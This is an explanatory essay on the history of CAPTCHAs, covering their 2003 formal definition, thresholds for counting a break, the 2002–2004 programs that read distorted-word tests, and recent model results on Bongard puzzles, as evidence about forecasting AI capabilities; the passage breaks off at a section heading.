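# What the history of CAPTCHAs shows about forecasting AI capabilities

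## What a CAPTCHA is and why each one is a forecast

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Websites put one in front of a poll or sign-up form to keep out bots, which are programs that pose as human visitors. For years the usual kind showed a word in warped letters and asked the visitor to type it. The name stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart, after the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, a human judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which, whereas in a CAPTCHA a program does the judging.

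A CAPTCHA program can grade a test it cannot pass because it starts from the answer. It picks a word, draws it, distorts the drawing and sends only the result, and the visitor has to identify the word. Around 2000, computers could easily distort an image of a word but were bad at reading distorted words, which most people could read at a glance.

Anyone who deploys a CAPTCHA is predicting that AI programs will stay worse than people at its task for long enough to make the test worth the trouble. We can check that prediction against the programs that researchers later published.

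### Origins, 1997 to 2000

Several people had the idea at about the same time. *Verification of a human in the loop*, an unpublished manuscript by the computer scientist Naor that later papers date to 1996 or 1997, proposed that a web service give each user a problem that humans find easy and on which "the best known programs fail" a non-negligible part of the time. Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, lists the other properties Naor wanted. A computer should be able to produce the problems and their solutions, people should be able to answer with a few keystrokes or a menu choice, and programs should keep failing even when the method for making the problems is fully public. Naor did not propose a particular test.

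In 1997, the search engine AltaVista used an early CAPTCHA to block automated submissions to its index. Anyone could submit web pages, and some site owners wrote programs that submitted them by the thousand to raise their ranking. *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (Lillibridge, Abadi and colleagues, 2001), the patent on the test, describes a server that picks random characters, varies their fonts, sizes and spacing, lays them over a confusing background such as a maze, and gives the user a few minutes to type them. The inventors judged eight characters and five minutes sufficient "at this time". One of them, Andrei Broder, estimated that the filter cut automated submissions by over 95% (Baird and Popat, 2002, *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*).

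Online polls were targets too. *CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, uses a November 1999 poll on the best graduate school in computer science to show why such a test would be useful. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times. The next day, students at MIT responded with their own program. Each program cast more than 21,000 votes, and MIT won by 124. No other school reached 1,000.

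In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist of the web portal Yahoo, brought a similar complaint to Carnegie Mellon. *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* (Robinson, 2002) reports that companies were running programs that chatted with people in Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise or to collect personal details, and that spammers' programs were opening free accounts by the hundred. The cryptographer Manuel Blum and his doctoral student Luis von Ahn led the group that took up the problem, without knowing of AltaVista's filter. One of their tests, Gimpy, showed seven distorted, overlapping words from an 850-word dictionary and asked for any three. Manber feared that it would drive away customers, so Yahoo adopted EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single distorted word on a noisy background. The best-known early CAPTCHA was therefore weaker than one its designers had already built, because it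 had to be easy enough for customers to tolerate.

### The definition of 2003

In 2002 the Carnegie Mellon group had working CAPTCHAs but no theory of them. To prove a theorem tying a CAPTCHA to a hard problem in AI, the group would have needed to define such a problem precisely. Blum told Robinson that they had "decided not to follow that route", but they did follow it a year later.

The definition that von Ahn and colleagues published has one part about humans and one about machines. The human part requires a test to be (α, β)-human executable, meaning that at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β. Only measurement can establish this, and the figure may differ between groups. For example, colour-blind people may do badly on a test that depends on telling colours apart.

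To define what is hard for machines, the paper first defines an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f). S is a set of problem instances, D is how often each instance comes up, and f maps each instance to its correct answer. For distorted words, S contains the distorted pictures and f maps each picture to its word. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is such a solution "and the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

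An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is a test that people can pass in the sense above and that also meets a second condition. Anyone with a program that passes the test with probability greater than η can use it to build a (δ, τ) solution to some (δ, τ)-hard problem. Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It shows that breaking the test is at least as hard as solving the problem behind it.

For example, suppose the hard problem is to name which of ten paintings appears in a distorted photograph. MATCHA, one of the paper's constructions, turns this into a yes-or-no test in which the visitor sees one clean painting and one distorted photograph and has to say whether they match. A correct "no" leads to another round, and any other answer ends the test. A program that passes 95% of the time could then be used to name the painting in a new photograph. The program would run ten times, once against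 each clean painting, and the answer would be picked at random from the paintings it called a match.

How well does this do? A program with a 95% pass rate misses a true match at most 5% of the time, and it wrongly reports a match for at most 10% of the wrong paintings. On average, then, the collected set holds no more than about two paintings, and the right one is nearly always among them. The general bound, for n images and a pass rate of η, is

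δ ≥ η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)),

which here gives 0.95 / 2, or 47.5%. Blind guessing would give 10%. If experts agree that nobody knows how to name such paintings 47.5% of the time within the time that ten runs take, they have also agreed that nobody knows how to pass the test 95% of the time. The guarantee weakens fast as the pass rate drops. At 50%, which a program reaches by always answering "match", the bound is about 4.5%, worse than guessing, so a practical version would have to repeat the test.

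The tests that websites used follow a second construction, PIX, which shows a distorted image and asks for its label. Yahoo's distorted word is one example. The reduction is almost trivial for these tests, because passing the test is the same as solving the problem. The security depends entirely on the assumption that reading words under the particular distortions used is hard for computers.

The "Public" in the name means that an attacker may know everything about the test except the random choices behind each challenge. Robinson relates that an early version of PIX failed this condition because an attacker with access to its database of labelled pictures could look up the answers. The designers responded by distorting each picture after drawing it from the database. If a test relied on a secret database, a leak could break it without revealing anything about AI. Because a true CAPTCHA hides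 so little, a break is evidence about what programs can do.

### Hard by agreement

Anyone can check whether a program currently solves a problem, but calling the problem "hard" is an expert opinion about work nobody has done yet. Yampolskiy remarks that the definition of a CAPTCHA rests on "democratic consensus", because if researchers call the problem hard, it must be hard. In 2002 that consensus was rather informal. The Carnegie Mellon group invited some prominent AI researchers to look at the puzzles and give their views.

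Von Ahn and colleagues explain that nobody can prove that no program passes a test that humans pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. A designer can only collect evidence that such a program is hard to write. If the mechanistic view is right, a mechanism that can pass each CAPTCHA already exists, and the only open question is when somebody will build another one.

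The definition refers only to current programs and doesn't specify how long a test should hold. Earlier statements included vague forecasts of duration. The wish list that Blum, von Ahn and John Langford drew up in 2000, which Baird and Popat reproduce, includes resistance to automatic attack "for many years even as technology advances". Robinson wrote that a good CAPTCHA needs a problem that researchers are confident will stay unsolved "for a very long time". By 2003 the formal requirements no longer included even a vague duration, so a test that fell after six months and a test that held for ten years could have met the same definition on launch day.

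The forecast behind a CAPTCHA is usually implicit, and its strength varies. A website that installs one may be assuming only that the gap between human and machine ability will last long enough to make the installation worthwhile. According to von Ahn and colleagues, AltaVista's filter was meant only to defeat off-the-shelf software for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text. Its designers were betting against products that a spammer could buy. The 2003 definition requires a stronger bet, against the best methods known to researchers. If a university laboratory broke AltaVista's filter, that would count against the stronger claim but not necessarily against the weaker one.

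The computer scientist Aaronson complained in *The Gödel CAPTCHA* that it was hard to know how secure the existing tests were.

### The win-win argument

Von Ahn and colleagues describe a "win-win situation" in which either a CAPTCHA works and websites can tell people from programs, or a program beats it and somebody has solved a useful AI problem. They picked problems whose solutions would have other uses. A program that names the painting in a photograph would help museum curators, and one that finds slightly altered copies of songs or images would help copyright owners. Von Ahn told Robinson that the group wanted people to break the tests "because we want people to do good AI".

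They also expected programs to beat their tests eventually. Blum agreed with Turing that machines would solve all of these problems in time, and pointed to chess, which people had once called too hard for a program to play at expert level. The 2003 paper generalises from chess, stating that most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised have eventually been solved. A forecaster would call this a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. It applied to CAPTCHAs too, because publishing one means stating an AI problem precisely and giving people a reason to attack it. Deploying a CAPTCHA therefore probably helps to close the gap between human and machine ability that it depends on.

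The second "win" is not guaranteed, because it requires the attacker's program to solve a broader problem than the one test. A program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik was already passing Yahoo's puzzle about 80% of the time, but von Ahn and colleagues concede that there is no formal proof that a successful program could read text distorted in other ways. They urge attackers to aim for methods that generalise, though a spammer has no reason to do so, or to publish. A website whose defence has just failed also gains little from progress in machine vision.

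If both outcomes count as success, a CAPTCHA's designer has little reason to say which one to expect by what year. That may be part of why so few designers gave dates.

### Why there is no longer key

Von Ahn and colleagues modelled this approach on cryptography, which also rests on problems that experts merely agree are hard. Much encryption is safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers into primes. They argue that an AI problem is no worse a foundation. Quantum computers might one day make factoring easy, and even without them, they expected numbers of 1024 bits (about 300 decimal digits) to be factored at some point. They cite a proposed factoring machine that would cost about ten million dollars in materials.

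The comparison with cryptography fails when a CAPTCHA needs to be repaired. A cryptographer who worries that 1024-bit numbers are no longer safe can keep the same method and move to 2048 bits. The key length is a security parameter, and increasing it makes the attacker's work harder without changing the problem. AI problems have no such parameter, as the paper acknowledges, though a site can ask for several correct answers in a row. When programs learn to read a given kind of distorted word, the designer has to find a different task.

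The authors think another difference makes up for this. An encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades, so its encryption must withstand programs that nobody has written yet. A CAPTCHA has to hold only for the few minutes in which the visitor answers. A program written next year cannot undo this year's protection, and the site can switch to a new problem when programs learn to solve the old one. This is correct, but it assumes a supply of new problems that computers can generate along with their answers, that people can solve in seconds, and that programs fail.

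In 2003, few tasks outside sight and hearing already seemed suitable for CAPTCHAs. Asking users whether a paragraph made sense didn't work, because programs were about as bad at writing sensible paragraphs as at recognising them, so a computer could not produce the questions. The group had also built Bongo, a test of visual logic puzzles in which the player has to find the rule that separates two sets of drawings. Von Ahn and colleagues report that programs had since become more reliable than people at solving such puzzles. Cryptographers can always use longer numbers, but each time programs beat a CAPTCHA, its designers have one fewer task on which people still outperform machines.

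### Some terms from forecasting

Turing's 1950 paper, by contrast, contained a proper forecast. He predicted that within about fifty years, computers would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would identify them correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. The date, number and procedure together form a *resolution criterion*, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast has come true, so Robinson could write in 2002 that Turing had been wrong, at least on the timing. The closest equivalent in the 2003 definition is η, the pass rate that no program should exceed, but the paper doesn't give a value of η for Yahoo's test or say until what year it should hold. The *lag* is the time between a forecast or deployment and the break that settles it, and a historian has to measure it afterwards.

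*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About four in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely will happen. Nobody can compute calibration for a phrase like "for a very long time", because it gives no probability.

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. It reaches *benchmark saturation* when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A CAPTCHA, which is meant to separate programs from people, can lose its value much earlier, because bots that fail most of the time can still get through often enough to make abusing a website profitable.

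## When a CAPTCHA counts as broken

Researchers disagree about how often a program must pass a CAPTCHA before the test counts as broken. Their thresholds range from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 20. To date when machines caught up with people, the threshold must be much higher, at the rate at which people pass. The date when a CAPTCHA was broken can therefore differ by years depending on the threshold.

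### How much success is too much

*Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) set the strictest goal. The Microsoft team wanted people to pass about 90% of the time, to spare visitors repeated attempts, and automated scripts to pass no more than 0.01% of the time. They based the limit for scripts on prices. They estimated that hiring people to solve the test on an email sign-up form would add at most about 0.002 cents to a spammer's cost per message. A spam message was worth at least 0.0025 cents, and often five or ten times that. They warned that even a program that passes 1% of the time may be too good when a failed attempt costs almost nothing.

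The threshold depends on money. If an attempt costs *c* and a pass is worth *v*, a program with success rate *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each pass, which cost *c*/*p*, so abuse is profitable when *p* is greater than *c*/*v*. If an attempt costs a thousandth of a cent and an account is worth one cent, the threshold is 0.1%. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and a program with a success rate between the two becomes a *usable break*, one that passes often and cheaply enough for automated abuse to be profitable, without any change to the program. *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)* (2005), by the same team, added the cost of writing the program, which an attacker can spread over more accounts at a large site than at a small one.

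The value of a pass also differs between sites. Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues, in *CAPTCHAs*, note that a bot advertising on a blog may do less harm than one trying to get into an email account. They cite a rule of thumb from the developers of reCAPTCHA, a popular service that showed words from scanned texts. Under that rule, a test is broken if programs can solve more than 5% of its puzzles.

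In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) counted a CAPTCHA as broken if a program could solve it at least 1% of the time. They thought Microsoft's goal of 0.01% was too ambitious because random guesses can beat it. Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy, for example, would have counted as broken at launch under Microsoft's goal, because it drew its words from a list of about 561, and a program that picked one at random would pass about 0.18% of the time.

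The 1% refers to *precision*, the share of correct answers among the challenges that the program attempts. Precision is a more lenient measure than the success rate over all challenges. A program that attempts only the easiest tenth and gets half of those right has a precision of 50% but passes only 5% of the challenges it receives. Websites often limit the number of attempts from one address, so an attacker has reason to skip hard challenges. Bursztein and colleagues also asked for a test set of at least 1,000 challenges that were new to the program, so that a program would need at least ten correct answers to reach 1%.

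"Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses" (2011) tested a program on the CAPTCHAs of 15 popular websites and services and counted 13 as broken. With a threshold of 10% the count would have been 11, with 25% nine, and with 50% only five. In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues used very simple attacks to pass Google's and Ticketmaster's CAPTCHAs about 4.9% of the time, which was enough to break both by the Microsoft and 1% standards but not by the 5% standard.

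None of these thresholds comes close to *human parity*, the point at which a program passes as often as people do. Bursztein and colleagues' program solved eBay's CAPTCHA between 25% and 49% of the time, which was enough to defeat its protection, while people solved it about 93% of the time. Parity is also lower on some tests than on others. People solved only about 72% to 75% of reCAPTCHA's challenges, compared with 95% to 98% of those used by the payment company Authorize.Net. The date of a usable break is what matters to a website owner, but a forecaster who wants to know when machines could read as well as people needs the date of parity.

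### Asking again

If a test has become too easy for programs, its designer can require several correct answers. Von Ahn and colleagues call this *gap amplification*, and proved in their 2003 paper that it works in principle for any test on which people do better than programs, however small the difference. In their simplest example, a program that passes 10% of the time has to pass twice in a row, which cuts its success rate to 1%.

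People make mistakes too, however. Suppose that they pass 90% of the time and the program 10%. Four rounds in a row bring the program down to Microsoft's 0.01%, but only 66% of people get through. The general version of the method therefore forgives some errors. The site runs *m* rounds, one after the other and each with a fresh challenge, and lets the visitor in after more than *k* passes. If people pass a single round with probability β and the best program with probability η, the site needs an *m* and a *k* for which

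P(a person passes more than *k* of *m* rounds) ≥ 1 − ε,

P(the program passes more than *k* of *m* rounds) ≤ ε,

where ε is the error rate that the site will tolerate on each side. (The paper prints the second condition with a sum from 0 to *k*. It has to run from *k* + 1 to *m* for the claim to hold.)

The number of rounds grows roughly as

*m* ≈ ln(1/ε) / (β − η)².

The number of rounds a site needs to tell a person from a program is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their pass rates, β − η. Over *m* rounds, the person can expect *m*(β − η) more passes than the program, but chance variation in both scores is proportional to the square root of *m*. If the gap halves, the site needs four times as many rounds to distinguish them equally reliably.

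The formula leaves out constant factors, and von Ahn and colleagues note that the true number is sometimes much smaller. The table shows the formula's numbers for β = 0.95 and ε = 0.05 alongside the smallest numbers that work, calculated from the two conditions above.

| Program's success rate per round (η) | Rounds by the formula | Smallest number that works | Time at ten seconds a round |
|---|---|---|---|
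| 0.30 | about 7 | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 0.85 | about 300 | about 90 | about 15 minutes |
| 0.93 | about 7,500 | about 1,500 | about four hours |

If a program solves 30% of the puzzles, the site can require four correct answers out of five, which a patient visitor might accept. When the program is only ten percentage points behind people, the site has to set 90 puzzles, and nobody will solve that many to open an email account. Repetition therefore stops being practical well before programs match people.

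These figures also understate the designer's task, since an ε of 5% lets in 500 times as many bots as Microsoft's goal of 0.01%. Limiting the program to 0.01% takes 13 rounds even when it passes only 30% of single rounds. Some designers built the repetition into a single challenge. Microsoft's Asirra, for example, made visitors sort twelve photographs of cats and dogs.

Amplification can also shut people out. If a person with poor eyesight and a program each pass 85% of single rounds, a test built to reject the program 95% of the time will also reject the person 95% of the time. The 2003 definition permits this because it requires only that some fraction α of people do well. Repeating rounds makes people in that fraction more likely to pass but makes many others less likely to.

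### Errors in the dates

Even with an agreed threshold, it can be unclear when a CAPTCHA became breakable. The usual date is that of the *first break*, the first published program to pass at a rate the designers had ruled out, but publication can come long after such a program was possible. Bursztein and colleagues knew of no earlier reported breaks of any of their 15 CAPTCHAs, so their 13 breaks all date from October 2011, however long each test had been in use. The team broke seven of the 13 without having to write a new algorithm, so those seven had probably been breakable for some time, and their date mostly reflects when somebody tried.

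Spammers don't publish their breaks, and even a website's owner may not notice one. Robinson reported in 2002 that abusive sign-ups at Yahoo kept rising after the company installed EZ-Gimpy. Udi Manber could not tell whether the abusers' programs were solving the puzzles or getting around them, and at least some companies seemed to be employing people to open accounts by hand. A spammer may have had a program that could solve the puzzles that spring, but no record of one exists.

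A test that nobody attacked has no break date. Statisticians call its lifetime *censored*, because they know only that it lasted at least until observation stopped. The lifetimes of Google's test and reCAPTCHA, which resisted the 2011 program, are also censored, but they are informative because somebody competent tried to break the tests. We learn almost nothing from an obscure test that lasted ten years without an attack. Counting it as a success would lead us to overestimate how long CAPTCHAs last, but leaving out every unbroken test would lead us to underestimate it, because the tests that held out longest are the most likely to be missing.

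A CAPTCHA may also change while keeping the same name. Baecher and colleagues advise taking claims that someone has broken reCAPTCHA "with a grain of salt", because the service altered its images often and each claim applies to one version at one time. In December 2009, for example, a researcher named Wilkins published an attack that solved ten of 200 challenges (5%), and reCAPTCHA changed its design shortly afterwards. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 9%, so we can't tell whether that version was broken under the 5% rule.

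### Shortcuts

Many breaks exploit a regularity that the designer left in the puzzle, so a sceptic can object that they show nothing about what machines can do in general. In 2009, for instance, the German government included a CAPTCHA in its application form for subsidies to replace old cars. Baecher and colleagues noticed that the characters were always the darkest thing in the picture, so they turned everything lighter white. A black line ran through the text, but it always ended in the upper right, so a program could trace it from there and delete it. Matching the remaining shapes against stored examples then solved 68% of the challenges. On eBay's and Baidu's tests, the letters ran together, but Bursztein and colleagues found that a program could make an educated guess about where to separate them because the number of characters was fixed.

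The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik made a similar complaint in 2002, before most of these attacks existed. He told Robinson that writing a dedicated program for each puzzle was probably feasible but a waste of time, because a simple change to the puzzle would defeat the program. Early experience supported his view, as designers responded to most of the first cracks with small repairs that stopped that particular attack.

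The objection is a good one against headlines claiming that machines can now read distorted text, but it is weaker against the designers' own forecast that no program would pass this test. The 2003 definition of an AI problem includes the distribution its instances come from, so the fixed ink colour and length are part of the problem. The program that used them to pass the test solved the problem as the designers stated it and proved their forecast wrong, although they had a broader problem in mind.

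One can check whether a break reflects a more general ability by running the program on tests its author did not have in mind. The seven CAPTCHAs broken in 2011 without a new algorithm are evidence of such an ability. If a program fails as soon as the designer moves a line, the break is instead evidence that the designer was careless.

### Bongo and Bongard's problems

The Carnegie Mellon group's puzzle Bongo is a harder case, because the report of its defeat seems to describe a general ability. Bongo is named after Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist whose book on pattern recognition contained 100 visual puzzles. (Robinson dates the book to 1951, but according to Foundalis's *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard*, it came out in 1967.) Each puzzle shows six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them. For example, the left-hand drawings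 might all be triangles and the right-hand ones quadrilaterals. Bongo showed two sets of four blocks and asked the visitor which set each of four more blocks belonged to.

A visitor who assigns the four blocks at random gets all four right one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. That exceeds the 0.01%, 1% and 5% thresholds, so random guessing alone is enough to break a single round of Bongo. Requiring four correct rounds in a row would have reduced the success rate of guessing to below 0.01%.

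Robinson reported in April 2002 that Bongo "has been completely defeated" after years of effort, and credited Harry Foundalis of Indiana University with a program that quickly solved the underlying pattern recognition problem. Foundalis claimed much less, writing on his page about the program, *Phaeaco*, that it "can now solve a few problems". It solved its first Bongard problem in May 2003, a year after Robinson's article, and had solved 15 by November 2004. It solved three of those in all 50 of its runs, but another in only three runs. Foundalis's dissertation, *Phaeaco* (2006), came out four years after Robinson's article.

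Bongo may still have been easy to beat. A computer had to generate its puzzles, so it could use only rules programmed into it, and a CAPTCHA's code is public. An attacker could try each rule until one separated the two sets, without being able to solve the puzzles that Bongard drew by hand. If so, the 2002 date may be right for Bongo, but it is far too early for the ability to solve Bongard's own puzzles.

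Bongard's original problems would make a poor CAPTCHA because most people can't solve enough of them. In *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), Wüst, Woydt and colleagues gave 99 of them to 20 people recruited online. The best participant solved 68, and the average was about 47. They also tested vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take images as well as text. OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 43 out of 100, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 31 and GPT-4o with 25. When o1 chose from ten possible answers instead of writing its own, it got 91 right.

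Models that answered correctly could not always recognize the pattern in the drawings. In a separate task, Wüst and colleagues gave the models the correct rule and asked them to sort each problem's twelve drawings by it. No model sorted all twelve correctly for more than 30 of the problems. Claude and GPT-4o almost always answered "clockwise" when asked whether spirals turned clockwise or anticlockwise. o1 solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts, but it could also sort the drawings and list the right rule among its hypotheses for only 14 of them.

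A later system passed the human average. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose a dozen rules for each problem and write short image-analysis programs to check them. A search procedure tuned the programs' numbers, such as how long and thin a shape must be to count as elongated. If no program sorted at least 90% of the example drawings correctly, the model fell back on judging them in words. Claude solved 44 problems alone and 51 with the programs.

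The problems and their solutions have been public for decades, so Claude may have remembered some answers. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides, and accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%. But they ran the check on a task that supplied the rule. The score of 51 comes from a task in which Claude had to find the rule itself, and the check is weak evidence about whether it recalled published solutions there.

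Newer sets of puzzles reduce that worry, and the models in these studies did worse on them. For *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) used realistic generated images to turn 54 puzzles into 5,400 new ones. The best of four open models picked the right rule 91% of the time from two options, but only 57% from 16. In *COCOLogic-V2* (2026), which uses real photographs and few examples, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 68.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

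*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tested people and AI agents on a game in which players look for a hidden rule that some pictures of coloured blocks obey. Players can propose new scenes to test their ideas. People found the rule in 73.3% of their games, and an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small model, found it in 44.5% of a larger set of games. The researchers also found that an agent can label scenes accurately without having found the rule. Bongo asked only for labels, so a program could have passed it without finding the rule.

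All of these models are older or smaller than the best of late 2026. The nearest current evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that require working out rules on grids of coloured cells. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 scores of 95.8% on the second version and 100% on the third, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores of 93.8% and 97.7%. Such models now have little trouble finding a rule from a few examples. The scores don't directly show how they would do on Bongard's drawings, because grid cells are easier to make out than the bend of a hand-drawn spiral, but these models would very likely solve more than 51. The published results alone show that the average person no longer had a lead on those drawings by February 2026, almost 24 years after Robinson reported that a program had solved the underlying problem.

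## Distorted text, 2000 to 2004: the first predictions and the first breaks

Distorted text is a better case than Bongo for comparing forecasts with results. In 2001 and 2002, several named experts predicted in print how hard it would be for a program to read the warped words on sign-up forms, and within months some of them had written such programs.

### A forecast from decades of slow progress

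Henry Baird, an OCR specialist at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), had built a mathematical model of how printing and scanning damage text, covering ten effects such as blur, speckle and jitter. In September 2001 he, Allison Coates and Richard Fateman presented PessimalPrint, a CAPTCHA that did this damage on purpose. It picked one of 70 common English words, set it in one of a few typefaces and degraded the image until letters ran together or broke into pieces.

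The team tested three commercial OCR programs and ten Berkeley graduate students. According to Baird and Popat, the team found a range of settings at which the students could always read the word and the programs never got it right. Robinson reported that on most images the programs couldn't even guess at a single letter.

The team chose that range of settings because these three programs failed there, so the test is weaker evidence than it seems. A fourth program might have done better. The test also couldn't show how long the failure would last, so the team relied on history. In the journal version of *PessimalPrint*, Baird, Coates and Fateman (2003) argued that OCR and other kinds of machine vision had improved slowly over many decades, so PessimalPrint would probably "defy automated attack for many years". The journal accepted the article on 28 March 2002.

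Baird and Kris Popat, also of PARC, repeated the argument that August. They wrote that the gap between human and machine vision was wide and "only slowly narrowing", and that four decades of technical work had not solved the problem of reading badly degraded text. Machine vision programs could be accurate, fully automatic or versatile, but few if any were all three. They acknowledged that they had little evidence, and asked how anyone could support such a "well-informed intuition" with enough experimental data.

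A program that knew PessimalPrint's 70 words could pass about 1.4% of the time by picking one at random, without reading the image. That is enough to count as a break under the 1% rule that Bursztein and colleagues later used. A longer word list would have fixed this weakness. The forecast is more interesting as a prediction about reading the words.

### Asking someone who might try

Jitendra Malik of Berkeley was one of the experts who examined the Carnegie Mellon group's puzzles. Robinson published Malik's opinions in April 2002, a few days after the journal accepted the PessimalPrint article. Malik thought AltaVista's test was the easiest to break and predicted that he could defeat EZ-Gimpy, the single-word test that Yahoo used, fairly easily. He said of full Gimpy, which used several overlapping words, "I don't know how to solve it, yet."

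In the same article, Baird warned that even a program dedicated to a single CAPTCHA was harder to write than it looked to people who had never tried, because it had to cope with so many variants of the image. He said it would need to be fully automatic, fast, accurate and able to handle a wide range of images, and that engineers could usually manage only two or three of these at once.

Manuel Blum predicted that machines would eventually solve all such problems, but he gave no date, so almost any outcome would have been compatible with his prediction.

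Malik's prediction about EZ-Gimpy was close to a statement of his own plans, because he already had a method he could try. He and his former student Serge Belongie had recently developed shape context matching, which recognised objects in standard test collections with more than 99% accuracy.

### The breaks of 2002

Baird was one of the first to break Yahoo's test. *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002), a follow-up published that November, reported that he and Monica Chew, a graduate student at Berkeley, modified an OCR program until it passed about 20% of the time. That rate is four times the most lenient threshold in the previous section. But the program was deterministic and always solved the same images, so Yahoo could in principle have stopped it, though not other programs, by running it on every new image and throwing away the ones it could read.

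In September 2002 Malik and his doctoral student Greg Mori produced one program that solved more than 80% of EZ-Gimpy's images and another that passed full Gimpy about 20% of the time. Five months earlier, Malik had said he didn't know how to solve the full version. Yahoo had started using its test in 2001, according to Crissey (2002), an Associated Press reporter, so this break came between nine and 20 months after deployment.

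Blum was delighted, particularly because the method was so general. Udi Manber of Yahoo told Robinson that it was nice from an academic point of view, "but with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done." Yahoo was still using EZ-Gimpy the following year.

### How shape context matching works

Suppose a program has to decide whether a warped shape is an A. It finds the edges in the image, picks a set of points along them, and records for each point roughly where the others lie. A point at the tip of an A has nearly all the others below it, while a point at the foot of the left leg has them above it and to the right. This record is the point's *shape context*. Formally, the shape context of a point *p* is a histogram,

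*h*(*k*) = the number of other points *q* for which *q* − *p* falls in bin *k*.

The bins are arranged like the cells of a dartboard centred on *p*, with rings that get wider towards the outside. The histogram therefore records the positions of nearby points more precisely than those of distant ones. If a distortion moves part of a letter slightly, most points stay in the same bins, so the program can still match the letter to a clean copy.

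Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, their conference paper of June 2003, added the direction in which the edges in each bin run. For EZ-Gimpy, their first program looked for letters and then assembled them into words:

1. It stored about 2,600 shape contexts, taken from one clean picture of each letter of the alphabet.
2. It sampled 30 to 50 points in the puzzle image and compared them with the stored ones. Each good match counted as a vote for a certain letter at a certain place, which left between five and 30 guesses.
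3. It linked guesses that could be neighbours in a word, and crossed out every dictionary word that contained a run of three letters not found among the links. "Profit", for example, survived only if "pro", "rof", "ofi" and "fit" were all there. Usually between one and ten of the 561 words remained.
4. It bent the stored letters of each remaining word to fit the image and chose the word that needed the least bending.

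The last step is slow, so the program uses the faster steps before it to eliminate nearly all the candidates. The first version took about a minute per image. Mori and Malik later reported a time of a few seconds on their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*.

Mori and Malik wrote a second program for full Gimpy. The version they attacked showed ten words in overlapping pairs, some of them repeated, from a dictionary of 411. (Robinson had described a version with seven words and a dictionary of 850.) Where two words overlap, a patch the size of one letter is nearly unreadable, even for people, but the whole word is often clear, so the program worked with whole words. It started from the first or last two letters, which were often the easiest to make out, and used them to cut the dictionary to about 20 words and then to about four. For each of these, it erased the word's edges from the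 image and tried to read the word underneath. It then drew the 16 possible pairs, compared the drawings with the puzzle and submitted the three words that fitted best.

### From 83% to 99%

The letter-based program read 158 of 191 EZ-Gimpy images correctly, or 83%. The whole-word program, which Mori and Malik had designed for the harder test, read 176 of the same images, or 92%. Thayananthan and colleagues, using a different way of matching outlines, reported 93% at the same conference.

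The figure for full Gimpy is less certain. Mori and Malik reported a success rate of 33%, but they had tested the program on only 24 images, of which it passed eight. The true rate could plausibly have been from about 16% to 55%. Even the low end is far above every threshold for a usable break. A program that identified each word correctly 70% of the time would get three in a row about 34% of the time, so it did not have to be especially good at reading to reach the reported rate.

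A year later Moy, Jones and colleagues at Areté Associates, a company in California, raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*. Their program compared the puzzle with a template of each of the 561 words. It found the three most distinctive spots in each template, looked for them in the puzzle, and then laid 24 small patches of the template outwards from there, trying each patch in 45 stretched or rotated forms. Its answer was the word whose patches fitted best. The program took about 18 seconds per image and made ten mistakes in 1,000 images.

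We can date human parity from this result without knowing exactly how often people passed EZ-Gimpy. Even if people passed every time, they were ahead of programs by at most one percentage point by 2004. With a gap that small, requiring more rounds would not fix the test.

All of these programs benefited from the short dictionary. Gimpy-r, another test from Carnegie Mellon, showed four random letters instead of dictionary words. It used only 19 letters, but that still allows 130,321 combinations, too many for Moy and colleagues to compare one by one. Instead, they separated the letters, straightened each one and measured how far its outline was from a standard letter's. This solved only 52% of the images. They then tabulated which letters the program mixed up and raised the rate to 85% by writing special rules for the difficult pairs. To tell an h from an n, for example, they compared the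 height of the arch with the height of the letter.

Luis von Ahn, who had helped design the test, then gave Moy and colleagues 736 images for a blind trial. Removing the dictionary had made the test harder, but their program still solved 576 of the images, or 78%. They attributed the drop to having tuned their rules too closely to their own images. The blind result is probably the most trustworthy number from these years, because they did not choose the images.

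### Was it good AI?

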